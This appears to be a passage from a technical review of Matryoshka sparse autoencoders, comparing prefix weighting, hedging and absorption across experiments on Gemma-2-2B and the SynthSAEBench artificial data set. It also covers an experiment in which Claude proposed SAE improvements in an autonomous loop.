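For the language-model test, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The prefixes held 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest prefix had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix's weight was the next larger one's multiplied by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest prefix are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1.

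A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and it still did well on absorption. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) improved at higher multipliers. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why SCR and TPP disagreed, since both should measure how well an SAE separates concepts. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier, so noise between runs is a smaller concern here than in most comparisons of nested SAEs.

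The disagreement matters less after Chanin's 2026 audit, which found both tests unreliable. That leaves probing and splitting as the main evidence for weaker nesting. None of these tests measures hedging directly, and Chanin and colleagues did not report the hedging degree of their weighted SAEs. Less hedging should improve probing, but the better probing score at 0.75 does not establish that hedging fell.

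### Other ways to strengthen or weaken nesting

Bussmann and colleagues had also varied the strength of nesting, to check their design choices rather than test for hedging. They trained each variant on less than half as many tokens as in their main experiment. The table compares the variants with the standard design of five equally weighted prefixes.

| Variant | Absorption | Other results |
|---|---|---|
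| Weights proportional to the latents each prefix adds | More | Preserves the language model's predictions better, about as well as BatchTopK; lower SCR |
| Three prefixes | More | Preserves predictions better; lower SCR |
| Ten prefixes | Slightly less | Preserves predictions much worse; latents harder to describe |
| Stopped gradients | Less at low L0 | Preserves predictions worse; lower probing and SCR scores |
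| Random prefix sizes | About the same | Slightly lower probing and SCR scores |

Proportional weighting is close to a multiplier of 0.5. The five prefixes add latents in the ratio 1:2:4:8:17, so the smallest prefix has about 0.06 times the weight of the largest. A multiplier of 0.5 would make this 0.0625, and the other weights are similarly close. The two papers are therefore compatible. Halving the weight with each smaller prefix lost some of the protection against absorption, while reducing it by a quarter kept most of that protection.

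The best multiplier may differ between the two designs, though. The smallest prefix had 128 latents in Chanin and colleagues' SAEs and 2,048 in Bussmann and colleagues'. A smaller prefix should hedge more and so benefit more from a lower weight, so the best multiplier for the larger prefix could be closer to 1.

The stopped-gradient variant is the most informative about hedging because its early latents learn only from their own inner reconstruction, as in the bottom row of the table of weights. The calculation predicts no absorption and the strongest hedging for this variant. Its scores fit that prediction, as if the early latents had kept their coverage but lost their purity. Bussmann and colleagues did not examine the latents for mixed features, so hedging is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

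Hedging could also explain why the ten-prefix variant's latents were harder to describe, since its smaller first prefix should hedge more. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the exact number of prefixes is not critical and kept equal weights, which is reasonable if absorption and SCR matter most. However, they did not try a weighting between equal and proportional, where Chanin and colleagues found their improvement.

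### A test with known features

How closely a latent matches a true feature is easier to judge on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data set for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defined all 16,384 features themselves. Its activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and the procedure generates each one in four steps:

1. Draw which features are present. The commonest has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and weak random correlations link the features.
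2. Remove every child whose parent is absent. The hierarchy has 128 trees, in which each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root.
3. Keep at most one of the four children of any parent, as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. Then scale the child's strength with its parent's.
4. Add up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength, along with a fixed offset.

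An average vector contains 34 features. A typical feature direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a space the size of Gemma-2-2B's would be similarly crowded.

They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because a language model almost certainly has more features than any SAE has latents. Every SAE therefore lacks latents for three-quarters of the features, which makes the benchmark relevant to hedging. They compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per setting. The Matryoshka SAEs had equally weighted prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.

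Two scores measure how well the latents match the features. F1 here scores each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and features paired one to one. An SAE can have a high F1 and a lower MCC if its latents fire on the right inputs but have slightly wrong decoder directions.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC overall, despite explaining less of the variance in the activations than most other designs. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. The ranking agrees with the results on Gemma-2-2B, and here it can be checked against the true features.

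### Low sparsity budgets and inactive latents

The Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because too many of their latents were almost never active. At an L0 of 15, these rarely active latents were more common in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs. The latents still fired occasionally, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

The standard auxiliary loss trains inactive latents on the error of the full reconstruction. This is the wrong target for a latent among the first 128, because the reconstruction from its own prefix has a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss. This improved the Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0, but some latents stayed inactive. Bussmann and colleagues used the standard loss, so the benchmark tested a somewhat improved form of their design.

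A low sparsity budget can also cause hedging directly. In a toy model from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a loss calculated with too few active latents led to hedging. Adding a second loss with more active latents, weighted heavily enough, recovered the true features. An L0 of 15 is less than half the number of features in an average SynthSAEBench vector, so some of the decline there could come from hedging caused by the low L0 instead of from inactive latents.

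### How far the benchmark answers the objection

Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs on both measures of latent quality when trained with too few latents on data with hierarchies and correlations. They should have done worse if the harm from hedging outweighed the benefit of less absorption. The result is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that nesting merely replaces one fault with an equally bad one.

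It is weaker evidence that the inner dictionaries learn clean parents, because both scores average over all 4,096 latents and the first prefix contributes only 128 of them, or 3%. If hedging lowered the average cosine similarity of those 128 latents from 0.95 to 0.75, the overall average would fall by less than 0.01. Separate scores for each prefix would be a better test, because hedging should be worst among the latents that nesting is supposed to protect.

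The data could also favour the Matryoshka SAEs because its hierarchy has 128 roots, 512 features on the second level and 2,048 on the third, which are also the sizes of the first three prefixes. A real hierarchy would not match the design so neatly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly addressed this with a deeper hierarchy, in which each parent had two children and the trees were six levels deep. At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAE again had the best F1 and MCC, so its lead doesn't depend on an exact match.

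Stronger random correlations between features should increase hedging. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened these correlations, F1 fell slightly for the SAEs in general, and MCC showed no clear trend. The number of independent correlation patterns made almost no difference. The mild effect offers limited reassurance, because every variant kept the hierarchy, in which a parent and child are already strongly correlated. The benchmark therefore does not show how nested SAEs compare when there are many opportunities for hedging and none for absorption.

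The nested SAEs kept their lead in most of the other variants, but when the features' strengths varied widely, plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all the designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why. Feature strengths in a language model may also vary a good deal, so this exception deserves a closer look.

### Clean detection with tilted directions

A later experiment on the same data suggests that hedging harms a latent's direction more than its ability to detect a feature. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, propose and test improvements in a loop, with occasional hints. The resulting Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of 0.97, equal to the supervised probes, but its MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin had expected hedging to prevent an SAE with 4,096 latents from detecting features this accurately.

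The remaining error in direction would occur even if the parent latent detected its feature perfectly. Suppose that in the 15% and 5% example, the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when the parent is present. The decoder direction that minimises the inner error is then the average of the inputs on which the latent fires. A quarter of these contain the child, so the average is $d_1 + 0.25\,d_2$, about 14 degrees off the parent. Chanin found a similar limit in the benchmark, where a decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true feature activations, reached an MCC of only about 0.87.

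Hedging may therefore be a minor problem for detecting a concept. It matters more when someone adds a parent latent's direction to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, because this also adds the child features mixed into that direction.

One change in this SAE was to stop some of the gradients, so that each inner prefix learned from its own reconstruction and the full one, but not from the intermediate ones. When Bussmann and colleagues also blocked gradients from the full reconstruction, their scores on concept tests fell. This contrast fits the calculation in which the full reconstruction roughly halves the tilt. But Chanin also changed several other things, including the encoder and the way L0 fell during training, so the gain from this change alone is unclear.

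Chanin suspects the search adapted the SAE too closely to this one data set. His attempts to confirm the gains on language models have been inconclusive, partly because properly evaluating a single change can cost more than $1,000 in computing. The new encoder appeared to fail on language models at the setting that had worked best on the artificial data.
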